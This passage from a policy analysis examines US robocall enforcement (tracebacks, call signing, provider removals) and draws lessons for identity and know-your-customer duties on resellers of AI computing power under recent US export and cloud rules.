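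The industry explains the mixed record by saying that its defences worked and criminals adapted. USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls and Call-Based Fraud* states that scam robocalls are down more than 80 percent from their peak, but does not say when the peak was or how it counted the calls. The figure also leaves out unlawful telemarketing, which Quilici says is growing fastest. He told Murray and colleagues that unwanted calls fell until late 2023 because of the new law and enforcement, but that telemarketers then realised the government was mostly pursuing fraud. Both accounts could be right if scam calls fell while illegal sales calls rose.

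USTelecom says that some scammers have moved from foreign internet phone companies to SIM boxes, which are banks of mobile SIM cards, inside the United States. Calls from SIM boxes avoid some of the checks on internet calls, and a campaign spread across hundreds of SIM cards makes too few calls from each one to attract attention. The ITG believes this method costs more than the older one, which suggests that the defences had made the older one less effective. Someone in the United States also has to look after each SIM box, and police can arrest that person. The ITG and the large mobile companies set up a task force to find the boxes, and USTelecom reports that calls from them have since declined.

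Other criminals break into the phone systems of real businesses. This saves them the cost of a SIM box or a shell company, and even a provider that checked its customers carefully would have approved the business. TNS (2025) describes a third route, through smaller carriers' older networks, where signatures get lost.

Live calls are a more expensive substitute for robocalls because someone has to make them. They can also be more profitable, since a person can respond to a victim's doubts. USTelecom says that criminals increasingly choose specific victims and sometimes know which bank a victim uses. The ITG traced more than twice as many live scam calls in 2024 as in 2023, partly because it decided to look for them. AI could remove much of the extra cost. The FCC has warned of automated calls that mimic a real conversation, and a victim who doesn't realise that the caller is a machine would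 report a live call. Complaint data would then overstate the shift from robocalls to live calls.

Some scammers use both calls and texts. TNS found that 48 percent of robotext scams in December 2021 came from someone who also made spam robocalls. Scam texts nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, according to Murray and colleagues, and by 2025 texts were the most common way for impostors to make contact. It is unclear how much of this growth came from people who would otherwise have called, because texting scams could have grown even if nobody had tightened the rules for calls. Scammers may have switched in the other direction in the Philippines, where scam texts reportedly fell in 2025 while scam calls rose by 78 percent in the third quarter.

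People who lost money to text scams in the first half of 2025 lost an average of $1,452, compared with $3,690 for phone scams. A scammer who moves from calls to texts may therefore take less money from each victim, but could still take more in total by reaching many more people.

Some callers only change their company's name. John Spiller, who never paid the FCC's $225 million fine, was accused of evading a 2023 court order by starting new phone companies, including one called ATX Telco. In 2025, eight state attorneys general had him permanently banned from working in telecoms. A personal ban is harder to evade than the removal of a company, although Spiller could still try to work through someone else.

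The apparent location of illegal calls has changed most. About half of the ITG's tracebacks ended abroad in 2020. According to TransNexus, fewer than 10 percent did in 2025. The ITG relies on providers to say which country they are in, partly through their filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database, so the drop may not mean that foreign scammers have stopped calling. A call centre in India that works through a shell company registered in Wyoming could count as American. Foreign providers have a reason to register this way because they face extra suspicion.

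The Royal Tiger case shows that a company's address may reveal little about who runs it. The FCC describes Royal Tiger as a group of people and companies in the United States, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates that repeatedly carried calls impersonating banks, utilities and government agencies. Indian investigators arrested its alleged leader in June 2025. The figure for foreign tracebacks is based on where the first provider claims to be, and the person giving the orders may be somewhere else. Some of the fall in that figure is probably still real, because SIM boxes do place calls from inside the United States.

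### A few large sources and many new companies

Illegal calls seem to pass through a small number of companies. The FCC says ZipDX told it that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls ZipDX had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90 percent. The Robocall Mitigation Database had 10,872 filers at the time, so the 25 carriers made up about 0.23 percent of them.

This figure needs to be compared with large carriers' share of the country's legal traffic, which the FCC's notice does not give. A few large carriers handle much of that traffic, so they would carry many illegal calls even if they were no worse than other carriers. ZipDX's sample may also over-represent the campaigns that its monitoring catches most easily.

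Walker examined 1.77 million complaints that the FTC published between October 2024 and July 2025, and looked up which provider held each number the caller had displayed. Twenty-three providers held the numbers in 74 percent of the complaints, but only 19 percent of assigned number ranges. Relative to their share of number ranges, they attracted about 12 times as many complaints as all the other providers.

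Walker concludes that most of these callers were not spoofing. If they had been inventing numbers at random, each provider would have drawn complaints in proportion to how many numbers it held. The 23 companies mostly sell internet phone numbers to businesses and resellers, so the simplest explanation is that the callers rented the numbers. A spoofer could copy these companies' numbers, but would have little reason to. However, the company that holds a number may not have carried the call, and it may have sold the number to a reseller without ever dealing with the caller.

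Regulators could get quick results by focusing on companies near the middle of the network. In August 2025, state attorneys general warned 37 providers that they appeared to be carrying illegal robocalls, and told 99 other companies that they were doing business with one of the 37. The Idaho Attorney General's *Attorney General Labrador Begins Phase 2 of Operation Robocall Roundup* reports that at least four providers then closed high-risk customers' accounts. That is a modest result from so many letters. The attorneys general have since written to Bandwidth, Inteliquent, Peerless and Lumen, which are much larger and have far more to lose.

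At the other end of the market, new companies keep appearing. In 2023, tracebacks led to 270 providers that the ITG had never seen before, and in 2024 they led to 275, according to the FCC. In 2025, tracebacks led to an average of at least 30 new providers a month, a rate of at least 360 a year.

How many of these companies are active at once depends on how quickly the FCC removes them. If companies arrive at a steady rate and stay until the FCC acts, the relation is simple:

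**active companies = new companies per month × months until removal**

If 30 new companies appeared each month and the FCC took 24 months to act against each one, roughly as long as it has taken with providers that ignore tracebacks, 720 would be active at any time. If it took two months, 60 would be active. The FCC could get to 60 by acting sooner, without finding more companies than it does now.

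These numbers are illustrative. Many newly traced providers are honest firms that unknowingly carried a bad call. If only a third were complicit, the totals would be 240 and 20, but faster removal would still cut the number by eleven twelfths. Faster removal would have less effect if dishonest companies closed on their own. If a typical shell company lasted only six months before its owner abandoned it, there would be 180 active companies under the slow system and 60 under the fast one, a reduction of two thirds.

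Operators would also respond to faster removal by replacing their companies more often. To keep one company working at all times, an operator needs a new one every two years if removal takes 24 months, and every two months if removal takes two. If every operator did this, the number of active companies would not fall, but each operator would spend 12 times as much on new companies. That increase would matter more if stricter vetting made companies expensive to set up, so quick removal and stricter vetting work better together than separately.

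The number of calls might not fall with the number of companies, because the remaining companies could carry more. Three companies as busy as TollFreeDeals, the provider run from a house in Arizona, could carry all the scam and telemarketing calls that YouMail counts in a month. The FCC therefore needs to consider how many calls each provider sends when deciding which to investigate first, because removing a hundred inactive companies would not help the public.

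### Did the duties make the difference?

The timing is some evidence that the duties worked. The 62 percent fall that Walker describes began in July 2021, the month after the deadline for large providers to sign calls, and continued as the FCC extended its rules to more companies. Quilici also credits the law and enforcement with the decline, although his company would sell more blocking software if the problem looked hopeless. But TNS found that unwanted calls fell by 28 percent in 2020, before the signing deadline. Call centre closures during the pandemic may explain much of that earlier fall, which shows that call volumes can change substantially for reasons unrelated to the rules.

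Academic researchers are mostly sceptical about signing. Wang and colleagues point out that robocalls reached a record in October 2022, after the signing requirement took effect, and that a signature authenticates only the carrier. Altwlkany and colleagues write that the system has "frankly, not been effective", citing earlier research that robocallers adapted by using foreign routes and older circuits that cannot carry signatures.

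Wang and colleagues' criticism of the design is stronger than their evidence from call totals. Robocalls might have grown even more without signing, since calls were getting cheaper and AI voices more convincing. They also propose a rival system in which the recipient's phone checks a call by contacting the displayed number. This would catch a caller who displayed somebody else's number, but it would not stop the callers in Walker's data if they really had rented their numbers.

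A fairer test of signing is whether it reduced spoofing, which was its purpose. Complaints about false caller ID fell by 49 percent between 2021 and 2024, and kept falling in 2024 while other complaints to the FCC rose. That is what one would expect if signing had made spoofing less useful and callers had started renting numbers instead. Complaints are imperfect evidence, because people often cannot tell whether a number is false. Walker doubts that spoofing was ever the main cause of losses, although he thinks it may have been the main cause of complaints about unwanted calls between 2017 and 2019. If he is right about losses, signing could have been effective against spoofing and still made little difference to fraud.

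The FCC's removal of 1,388 providers in August 2025 offers another test. Two months later, YouMail's monthly robocall count reached its multi-year low. It rose in November and December, but December's 4.1 billion calls were still about 6 percent below the figure for a year earlier. *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (Linask, 2025) reports 18.9 billion calls in the first four months of 2025, an average of about 4.7 billion a month. In April 2026 the count was 4.2 billion. The removals may have contributed to the decline, but volumes had begun to fall before August, and the FCC removed most of the companies for bad paperwork. A new rule on who must sign calls also took effect in September 2025, which makes it harder to separate the causes.

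Comparisons with other countries are of limited help. Altwlkany and colleagues monitored more than 100,000 phone numbers for nine months and studied robocalls in 65 countries. They found the problem far more severe in the United States than anywhere else. This does not show that American policy caused the problem, which was already severe before 2019. The study also did not measure calls before and after a country changed its rules. Canada, which has required signing since November 2021, would be a good place to do that.

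Other countries' experience suggests that the number of robocalls is a poor guide to the money lost. Japan reported losing about $900 million to telephone fraud in 2025, more than twice as much per person as Americans reported losing, although the study found far more robocalls in the United States. South Korea's losses to voice phishing rose by 14 percent in 2024 to about $317 million, which is also more per person than in the United States. Japanese and Korean police may record a larger share of cases than the FTC does, so the real gap could be smaller, or Americans could even be losing more per person. But losses rose in both countries without robocalls on the American scale, so the weakness of the FCC's rules cannot fully explain the recent increase in American losses.

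Provider duties probably helped stop some of the largest scam campaigns and made spoofing less common, but did not keep unwanted calls down once telemarketers adapted. Tracebacks and blocking orders probably contributed more than registration, because they led to action against identified calls. Before August 2025 the FCC had removed only a handful of providers and had let some that ignored tracebacks stay connected for about two years, so the return of unwanted calls that year does not show that the duties cannot work.

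The FCC could get much better evidence at little cost. Downstream providers keep records of the calls they receive from each upstream company. If the agency collected these records for the weeks before and after it removed a company from the Robocall Mitigation Database, it could see whether that company's traffic disappeared or came back through another provider. It could then compare companies removed for illegal calls with those removed for bad paperwork to find out which kind of enforcement reduces calls.

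## 2021 to 2026: identity duties proposed for sellers and resellers of computing power

On January 19, 2021, five months before large telephone companies had to start signing calls, the US government took a first step towards similar duties for companies that rent out computers. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American sellers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. IaaS is the rental of servers, storage and networks on which customers can run whatever software they like.

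The order was aimed at hackers abroad, who can attack an American company from a rented American server, then abandon it and rent another before investigators get a court order. It also blamed foreign resellers of American capacity for making hackers harder to find. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the department to make sure foreign resellers checked their customers too, and to require reports when foreigners used American capacity to train certain large AI models.

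### What each company in a resale chain can see

Suppose an American company buys 20,000 AI chips and leases them to an American cloud company. The cloud company sells the use of 5,000 of them to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a start-up. Each company mainly knows the one it has a contract with:

| Company | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Who leases the chips, how much power they use | The reseller and the start-up |
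| Cloud company | The reseller's payments, how many chips it uses and for how long, the internet addresses of some logins | Who the start-up is, if it pays and connects through the reseller |
| Reseller | The start-up's contract, payment details and stated purpose | What the start-up is really computing, or whether it is reselling too |
| Start-up | Its own data, software and aims | – |

Cloud companies rent computing power from each other. CoreWeave, an American company that owns AI chips, reported in its 2025 share prospectus that 62 percent of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft, itself one of the largest cloud companies.

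Reuters documented a sale through a reseller in *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals to access high-end US chips, AI* (2024). According to a Chinese tender document, Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, for an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. American export rules barred companies from shipping those chips to China but did not restrict renting them out, so the purchase was apparently legal. The money would have paid for a few thousand hours on a single chip, far too little to train a large model. The sale became public only because the university published its tender, and a private buyer using the same reseller would not have left such a record.

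### How the 2024 rule would have worked

The Commerce Department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. It published its proposal in January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The proposal would have required every American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider to have a written "customer identification program". American resellers counted as providers, but they could adopt their supplier's programme instead of writing their own.

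A provider would have to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25 percent. If the customer and all its owners were American, the rule would require nothing more. Otherwise the provider would have to check documents or other evidence until it could reasonably believe it knew who the customer was. It would also have to decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify, and keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

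A hacker's obvious response would be to pose as an American. The proposal required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, but left the method to the provider. Some 2021 commenters had warned that skilled hackers would get past identity checks anyway. The department decided not to require national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

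**Foreign resellers.** In the example, the cloud company could keep selling to the Singapore reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme of the same standard. The cloud company would have to give the department a copy of that programme within ten days of a request, and list all its foreign resellers in a yearly certification. The list alone would have been useful to the department, which said it could not estimate how many foreign resellers existed because only the cloud companies had that information.

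If the cloud company received evidence that a reseller was not running its programme, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent hacking, the company had to take steps to close the reseller's account. The company had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of misuse. "Knowledge" included deliberately avoiding the facts, much like the test in the Telemarketing Sales Rule. The department's explanation of the rule was stricter than the rule's text, because it described a 30-day limit without mentioning any chance to fix the problem.

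The proposal was less clear about longer chains of resellers. If the Singapore reseller sold to a second reseller, it would have to identify that company as a customer, but the proposal did not specify who would make sure the second reseller checked its own customers.

**Training reports.** A provider would have to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's deal could result in the training of a large AI model useful for hacking. A foreign reseller would report to its American supplier, which would pass the report on. The report would include the names of the customer and its owners, the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, and a description of how the customer protected the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If a reseller did not comply and did not correct the failure, the supplier would have to suspend service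 to the reseller.

The duty could also arise during training. In one of the department's examples, a company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign customer, then learns partway through that the model will be more capable than planned. The company would have to report from that point. The department left the technical definition of a reportable model to later notices. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations to use until the department wrote a definition.

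**Exemptions.** A provider could avoid the identification duties by showing that it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. The department would consider whether the provider supervised its resellers effectively, helped the police and shared warning signs with other companies. This was sensible because an account's activity can reveal more than the documents its owner submits. An exempt provider would still have to file training reports.

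Under the proposed rule, the department could forbid or limit accounts, including reseller accounts, for a foreign person with a pattern of hacking from American servers or of supplying those servers to hackers. It could do the same for all customers in a country where many people misused American servers. Each restriction would last up to a year unless the department renewed it, but providers would not have to act on it for 180 days. The department had justified the rule by describing how quickly hackers move to new servers, so with this delay a restriction would have been nearly useless against an attack in progress. It might still have worked against an established reseller, which cannot change its name and customers so easily.

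Civil penalties could reach the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A person who wilfully broke the rule could face up to 20 years in prison.

### A proposal without a final rule

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as unfinished in March 2025, and as far as public records show, no final version had appeared by early December 2026. The proposal lost part of its basis in January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110, including its instructions on training reports and resellers' identity checks.

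Executive Order 13984 is still in force, and *House Document 119-13* (U.S. House of Representatives) cites it as part of the continuing national emergency over cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could therefore finish the rule on foreign customers without a new law, but it has not done so in the nearly six years since the order.

### California's cluster operators

California's legislature passed a version of the duty in August 2024 that covered American customers as well. Senate Bill 1047 mostly concerned AI developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer used enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records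 for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

Few companies would have qualified. At 16-bit precision, a common format for AI training, 10^20 operations a second is the theoretical maximum of about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent of that speed, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the bill's main threshold for a covered model. The Singapore reseller with 5,000 chips would have been far too small to qualify. The bill therefore would not have burdened small firms, but a customer could have escaped detection by using several smaller clusters.

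Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection, which was not specific to customer checks, was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than the risks of their use. The narrower AI law that Newsom signed a year later, Senate Bill 53, left out the duties for cluster operators.

### Export controls reach rented chips

Since then, the main federal effort has come through export controls aimed at limiting China's access to computing power. The United States has restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country.

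The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for chips worldwide, was partly meant to limit this, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In a policy statement on remote access issued at the same time, it warned that an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese firms and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This was guidance on existing law and did not require cloud companies to identify everyone they served. The department withdrew a later draft rule on worldwide permits in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

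Individual export licences have imposed some identity duties. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes licence terms that require the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" customer checks to keep prohibited users from accessing them remotely. If that company rents out capacity, the licence applicant must also confirm that nobody will transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users not listed in the licence, unless the government agrees.

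Congress has considered a broader power. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence before a foreign entity uses controlled technology through a cloud service, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*), but it has not become law. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, argues that the bill would stop adversaries from using the internet to access chips they aren't allowed to buy. In practice, such a licensing rule would require identity checks, because a cloud company can't tell whether a customer needs a licence without knowing who the customer is.

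### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department acted before the Senate did. Its rule on overseas data centres took effect on November 19, 2026, and is binding, unlike the 2024 proposal. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Huang had resigned days earlier after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys from Nvidia, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The New York Times had reported in 2025 that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get round export controls.

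*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States.

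Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The November rule therefore applies to far smaller customers than Senate Bill 1047 would have.

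A company can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among data centres that operate as one system, because the rule counts them together. It could still try renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies, but training one model across their chips would be slow and awkward. Data centres that already supplied more than the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

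Resale is a harder problem. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so a sale through the Singapore reseller could count. But the duty to get a licence depends on what the exporter knows, and the exporter may be several contracts away from the user. If Singaporeans owned the reseller but all its customers were in Shanghai, an ownership check would not reveal those customers. To identify them, the data centre would have to ask the reseller whom it serves and have some way to check the answer.

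The rule also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. When a Chinese customer rents them over the internet, neither the customer nor the data centre is exporting anything. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate these rentals.

In early December 2026 the position was as follows:

| Measure | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | The Commerce Department must propose identity checks on foreign IaaS customers | In force |
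| IaaS rule (2024) | American sellers and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers | Proposed, not final |
| Senate Bill 1047 (2024) | Operators of very large clusters identify customers | Vetoed |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Policy statement on remote access (2025) | Exporters watch for weapons and military-intelligence uses | Guidance |
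| Remote Access Security Act | Licences for remote access | Passed by the House only |
| Rule on overseas data centres (2026) | Licences and customer checks for supplying Chinese companies | In force, open for comment until January 19, 2027 |

### Proposals from researchers

Researchers proposed customer checks for a different purpose, to let governments see who is building the most capable AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a scheme modeled on banking. Cloud companies would identify customers who used more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change over time so that it applied only to the most advanced developers.

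They saw an advantage over controls on chip sales. A government can't easily recover a chip after an exporter has shipped it, but a cloud company can limit a customer's computing capacity and cut off access at any time.

Heim and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which proposed four roles for cloud companies: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against those who break them. To protect privacy, they proposed relying mostly on information that cloud companies already have and that does not reveal a customer's data or software. They argued that a company could often use this information to tell whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the customer had used.

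The amount is simple to estimate:

**total operations = number of chips × maximum speed of each × share of that speed achieved × seconds of use**

If the start-up in the example used all 5,000 chips for 60 days, and they were H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, it would perform about 10^25 operations. The cloud company knows from its billing records how many chips were used and for how long, so the main uncertainty is how close to maximum speed they ran.

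Resale weakens the method because the cloud company bills the reseller, not the reseller's customers. The cloud company can calculate the same 10^25 operations without knowing whether one start-up or 50 small businesses used them. A developer could also reach the 10^26 threshold by buying 10^25 operations through each of ten resellers, and no one supplier would see more than a tenth of the total. Only someone with all ten resellers' records, with the same customer identified in each, could calculate that total. Good identity checks therefore matter even if the cloud company can measure computing power perfectly.

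### Objections

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours technological innovation, supported the aim of the 2024 rule. But it told the department in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (ITIF, 2024) that flaws in the proposals would make them ineffective. This is a serious objection to checking only names and addresses, since a hacker could pass with stolen identity documents. It is weaker for a developer that needs thousands of chips for months, because such a customer has to pay millions of dollars from some source and can't easily abandon one account and open another.

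Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, backed the proposed identity checks despite their limits, but wanted the department to delay the monitoring of AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. If only American companies had to report, a foreign developer could avoid notice by renting elsewhere. Some of the 2021 commenters similarly warned that the power to restrict accounts would cause American companies to lose customers to foreign rivals. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this problem, because it applies to American chips in other countries' data centres, whoever owns them.

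The privacy objections concern Americans as well as foreigners, because the 2024 proposal would require providers to collect information from every customer to find out who was foreign. The department asked whether it should require providers to delete the data of customers who turned out to be American, but did not propose this. Several commenters wanted assurance that the rule would be compatible with European and Californian privacy law. A threshold like the one Egan and Heim suggested would avoid much of the problem, since a student renting one server would never reach it, but it would do little against hackers, who seldom need much computing power.

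The department estimated that the proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million and affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher count included all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, because some might also resell computing power and the department had no better figure.

That borrowed number is one of the few references to telephone resellers in the debate over computing power. Writers on customer checks for cloud companies have usually used banks as their model, and hardly any have drawn on the robocall rules. But a bank generally deals with the person whose identity it checks, while a cloud company that sells through resellers may never deal with the person using its chips.

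## What the telephone record suggests for compute resellers

The telephone rules are a closer model than the banking rules, because the FCC has spent years holding companies responsible for callers they had no contract with. How well the model would transfer to compute resellers is mostly inference, because the United States has never run a telephone-style regime for them, and the nearest rule, on chips in overseas data centres, is just over two weeks old.

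How well the robocall precedent fits compute resellers depends largely on the kind of misuse. A hacker who keeps attacking companies from rented servers resembles a robocaller, but a developer who secretly trains one dangerous model doesn't.

### A register of resellers

The Robocall Mitigation Database has force because telephone companies need to reach each other's customers, and a provider without an entry can't. Its weakness was in how providers were screened before being listed. Chase Tech got listed by submitting a medical article, and the FCC now proposes stricter screening.

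The counterpart for computing would be a public list of approved resellers, with a ban on supplying resellers that aren't on it. The ban would probably work best against a reseller that rents all its computing from a cloud company, since it would have nothing to sell once that company closed its account. A reseller that owns its chips doesn't need another computing company to accept its work, so it could keep serving customers for years without a listing and would need one only to get more chips. Foreign developers are also harder to exclude than foreign callers, whose calls must pass through an American gateway to reach American phones, so the list would have to cover American chips in other countries.

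The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already tried advance approval. In 2024, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a faster route for chip exports to data centres that BIS had approved as trustworthy, and other buyers could still apply for an ordinary licence. The November 2026 rule is tougher on chip designers. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized", and the rule narrows the ways to rebut this, as Morrison Foerster explain. A similar presumption for resellers would be milder than a ban, because an unlisted reseller could still buy capacity if it proved who its customers were.

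### Vetting the reseller

Carriers had little money to spend on vetting. At a tenth of a cent a minute, a carrier that spends $10,000 investigating an upstream provider must carry ten million answered minutes to earn it back. Compute contracts are much larger. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, a reseller with 5,000 chips pays its supplier about $88 million a year, and a $10,000 investigation would cost about 0.01% of that. Cloud companies can therefore afford to check their large resellers far more thoroughly.

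Recent cases suggest what resellers should look for. Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, to past Chinese state investment through other firms. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports that one of the two customers changed its name after its Chinese parent company was blacklisted. A supplier that checks only current names would miss such a company, but would have a good chance of finding the link if it also asked about former names and owners.

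Ownership records are limited evidence, because an old state investment doesn't prove that a government controls a company today, and a reseller with blameless owners may still accept any customer who pays.

### A mark of who vouched for the customer

Call signing has been more useful for finding the company that vouched for a caller than for guaranteeing that the company did so honestly, partly because false attestations had few consequences.

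A compute reseller could similarly attach a signed statement to each customer's account. The reseller would assign an A if it had verified the customer and knew who controlled that customer, a B if it knew who was paying but not who was using the chips, and a C if the customer was another reseller. The statement could carry a code in place of the customer's name, so the cloud company would know which reseller had vouched for the customer but not who the customer was. If every reseller derived the code from the same identity record, suppliers could also spot a customer buying through several resellers, unless it used different identities.

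Marking compute jobs would be technically easier than signing calls, because the cloud company controls the machines and could refuse to start a job without a mark, and no old telephone equipment would drop the mark along the way. But a customer could earn an A honestly and then give its password to someone else.

The marks would also take a long time to become informative. The designers of call signing expected providers to build a reputation from the calls they signed, and a large carrier signs enough calls for a pattern to show. A compute reseller might vouch for a few dozen big customers a year, so a single bad one would be little evidence of how careful the reseller had been.

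### Tracing misuse that nobody reports

Tracebacks start with someone who notices a call, and they succeed because every provider now has to answer traceback requests. Hacking from rented servers fits this model well. The victim's records show an internet address, which leads investigators to the cloud company, then to the reseller and its customer. A duty to answer within 24 hours would help them reach the customer before the customer moved to another server.

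Without such a duty, a supplier can decline to name its customer. According to the newsletter writer Shalev (2026), in *The Trail of Nvidia's Blackwell Chips*, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that the serial numbers on a banned Nvidia rack were its own and that it had shipped the rack to a customer in Malaysia, but would not name the customer. Shalev linked four companies to the rack by other means. If Gigabyte had been required to answer an investigator, the investigator could have had the customer's name the next day.

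Secret training is harder to trace than robocalls because it may have no victim to report it, and only the reseller and the customer need know about it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency was mapping Chinese companies' rental of chips overseas after the practice came to light through the Kimi K3 model. Officials had been slow to see how important the practice was, though they had not failed to enforce a rule, because the rentals were legal.

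Measuring power use might partly replace relying on complaints. Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a rhythm because thousands of chips repeat the same step together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to track that rhythm in a whole building's power use. In simulations where the operator made no effort to hide the rhythm, the method detected at least 96 percent of the training runs that the operator had declared to be the ordinary running of finished models, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

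Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of hiding, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, though a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of those runs. In small-scale tests, this method also took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to produce an equally good model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes another classifier with the same aim.

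These methods detect training, most of which is lawful. A power meter doesn't show who the customer is, and in a shared building it may not show which customer is training. An investigator who found a suspicious run would need a name, so better detection would make identity checks more useful. Detection also becomes less accurate when a customer spreads training across several providers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Misuse of finished models may be even harder to detect. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of using AI to find flaws in software, and says this might not reliably take enough computing to stand out.

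### Cutting off a reseller and keeping it out

A removal order can end a telephone provider's business in two days, but the owner can start another under a new name.

The resellers that are easiest to cut off can also return with the least effort. A cloud company can close an account within minutes, but a reseller that had nothing except that account can form a new company and apply to another supplier the same week. Removing it would achieve little unless suppliers shared what they knew about its owners.

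A reseller that owns chips has far more to lose. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) puts the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million, so 100 racks would cost $280 million to replace. But closing the reseller's account doesn't turn those chips off, so the supplier's main threat is to withhold the next delivery.

The chips can also outlast the company, and an owner in trouble could sell them to a new firm that it secretly controls. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the November rule took effect, many of them first meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. There is no sign that these sales were disguised transfers, but a busy second-hand market would make such transfers easier to hide. The rule covers later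 transfers and changes of use, even when the current holder had no part in the original sale, but to enforce this, officials would have to track where the chips went.

Removing a compute reseller might hurt honest customers less than removing a telephone reseller does. The cloud company already runs the machines, so once it had identified these customers, it could offer them direct contracts and keep their systems running while it closed the reseller's account.

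### What a supplier earns by looking away

A carrier that took SK Teleco's calls after repeated tracebacks risked very little. For a penalty to change a supplier's behaviour, roughly the following has to be true:

**profit from the reseller < chance of a penalty × size of the penalty**

The 2024 proposal on cloud customers allowed civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. If a cloud company makes a 25 percent profit on its sales to a reseller, the maximum penalty is eight times that profit. Ignoring violations then becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of that penalty exceeds one in eight. Telephone carriers faced a far lower chance of a penalty, and the government rarely collected the money. The government should find it easier to collect from cloud companies, which have assets and known addresses, than from a two-person carrier.

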